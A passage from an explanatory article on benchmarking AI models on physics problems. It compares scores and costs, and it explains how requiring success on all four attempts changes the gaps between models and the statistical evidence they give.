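| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The test separates the top two models from the other three, but not from each other. GPT-6 Astra and Opus tied without web search. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that Opus solved and three more, but if the two were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same model one time in four. The problems also aren't fully independent. GLM did worse with web search mainly because it made a sign error early in a group of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

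The only problem that no model solved gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. GPT-6 Astra seemed to fail several others, but the physicists who wrote them rechecked their own solutions, found subtle mistakes and confirmed that the model was right.

So moving from college problems to research calculations gave the strongest models little extra room to improve their scores, and the problems no longer correspond to a course. TheoPhysEval also tests only one part of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist first has to find an interesting question and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, current models are poor at choosing problems and at switching to a simpler one when stuck, although they couldn't measure this.

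Tests of whole research projects could fill that gap, but they cost more to run. With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.30 per calculation on TheoPhysEval. On *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which gives models start-to-finish physics research tasks, the same model at its highest effort setting averaged $26.91 and 1.7 hours per task. Running 100 tasks four times each would cost almost $11,000 for a single model.

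### Requiring success every time

Evaluators can also keep easy problems and mark them more strictly, by giving credit only if a model succeeds on every attempt. If attempts are independent, a model with accuracy p succeeds four times in a row with probability p⁴:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 and 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

A gap of 3 points becomes a gap of 11. Pass@4 has the opposite effect and pushes strong models closer together.

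Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* on 24 November 2026. It tests models on elementary tasks, with 544 prompts in groups of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed on all four attempts across a group, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

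If attempts were independent, success rates of 96% to 98% per attempt would compound to 85% to 92%, close to what the team found. Each of the five models also succeeded at least once on every group. Their failures therefore look more like occasional slips than an inability to do the tasks.

Counting a problem as solved only if a model gets it right on all four attempts widens the gap between models, but it also increases the sampling error, so the wider gap isn't stronger evidence by itself. Suppose two models with accuracies of 95% and 98% each make four independent attempts at 100 problems. The gap between their average accuracies and the gap between their all-four scores are both about 2.3 standard errors.

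All-four scoring adds information when attempts are not independent. A model that always solves the same 95% of problems and a model that has a 95% chance on every problem have the same average, but the first scores 95% on all-four scoring and the second 81%. The difference matters to a teacher who relies on a model to mark homework, because the teacher can learn which problems to check with the first model, while any of the second model's answers could be wrong.

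*Humanity's First Exam* doesn't measure college science, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. It also kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on everyday tasks.

The same measure could be calculated without extra runs on science sets where evaluators already repeat each problem. Ansari and colleagues made four attempts per question but published only the average and pass@4, which together give a range for the number of questions a model solved all four times. On the 82 sound questions from UGPhysics, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 77 at least once and failed 6 of its 308 attempts at those 77, so it must have solved between 71 and 75 every time. Claude Fable 5 solved 76 at least once but failed 16 of 304 attempts, so it solved between 60 and 70 every time. The two models are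 one question apart under pass@4 but between 1 and 15 apart under all-four scoring, and finding the exact gap would require the results for each question.
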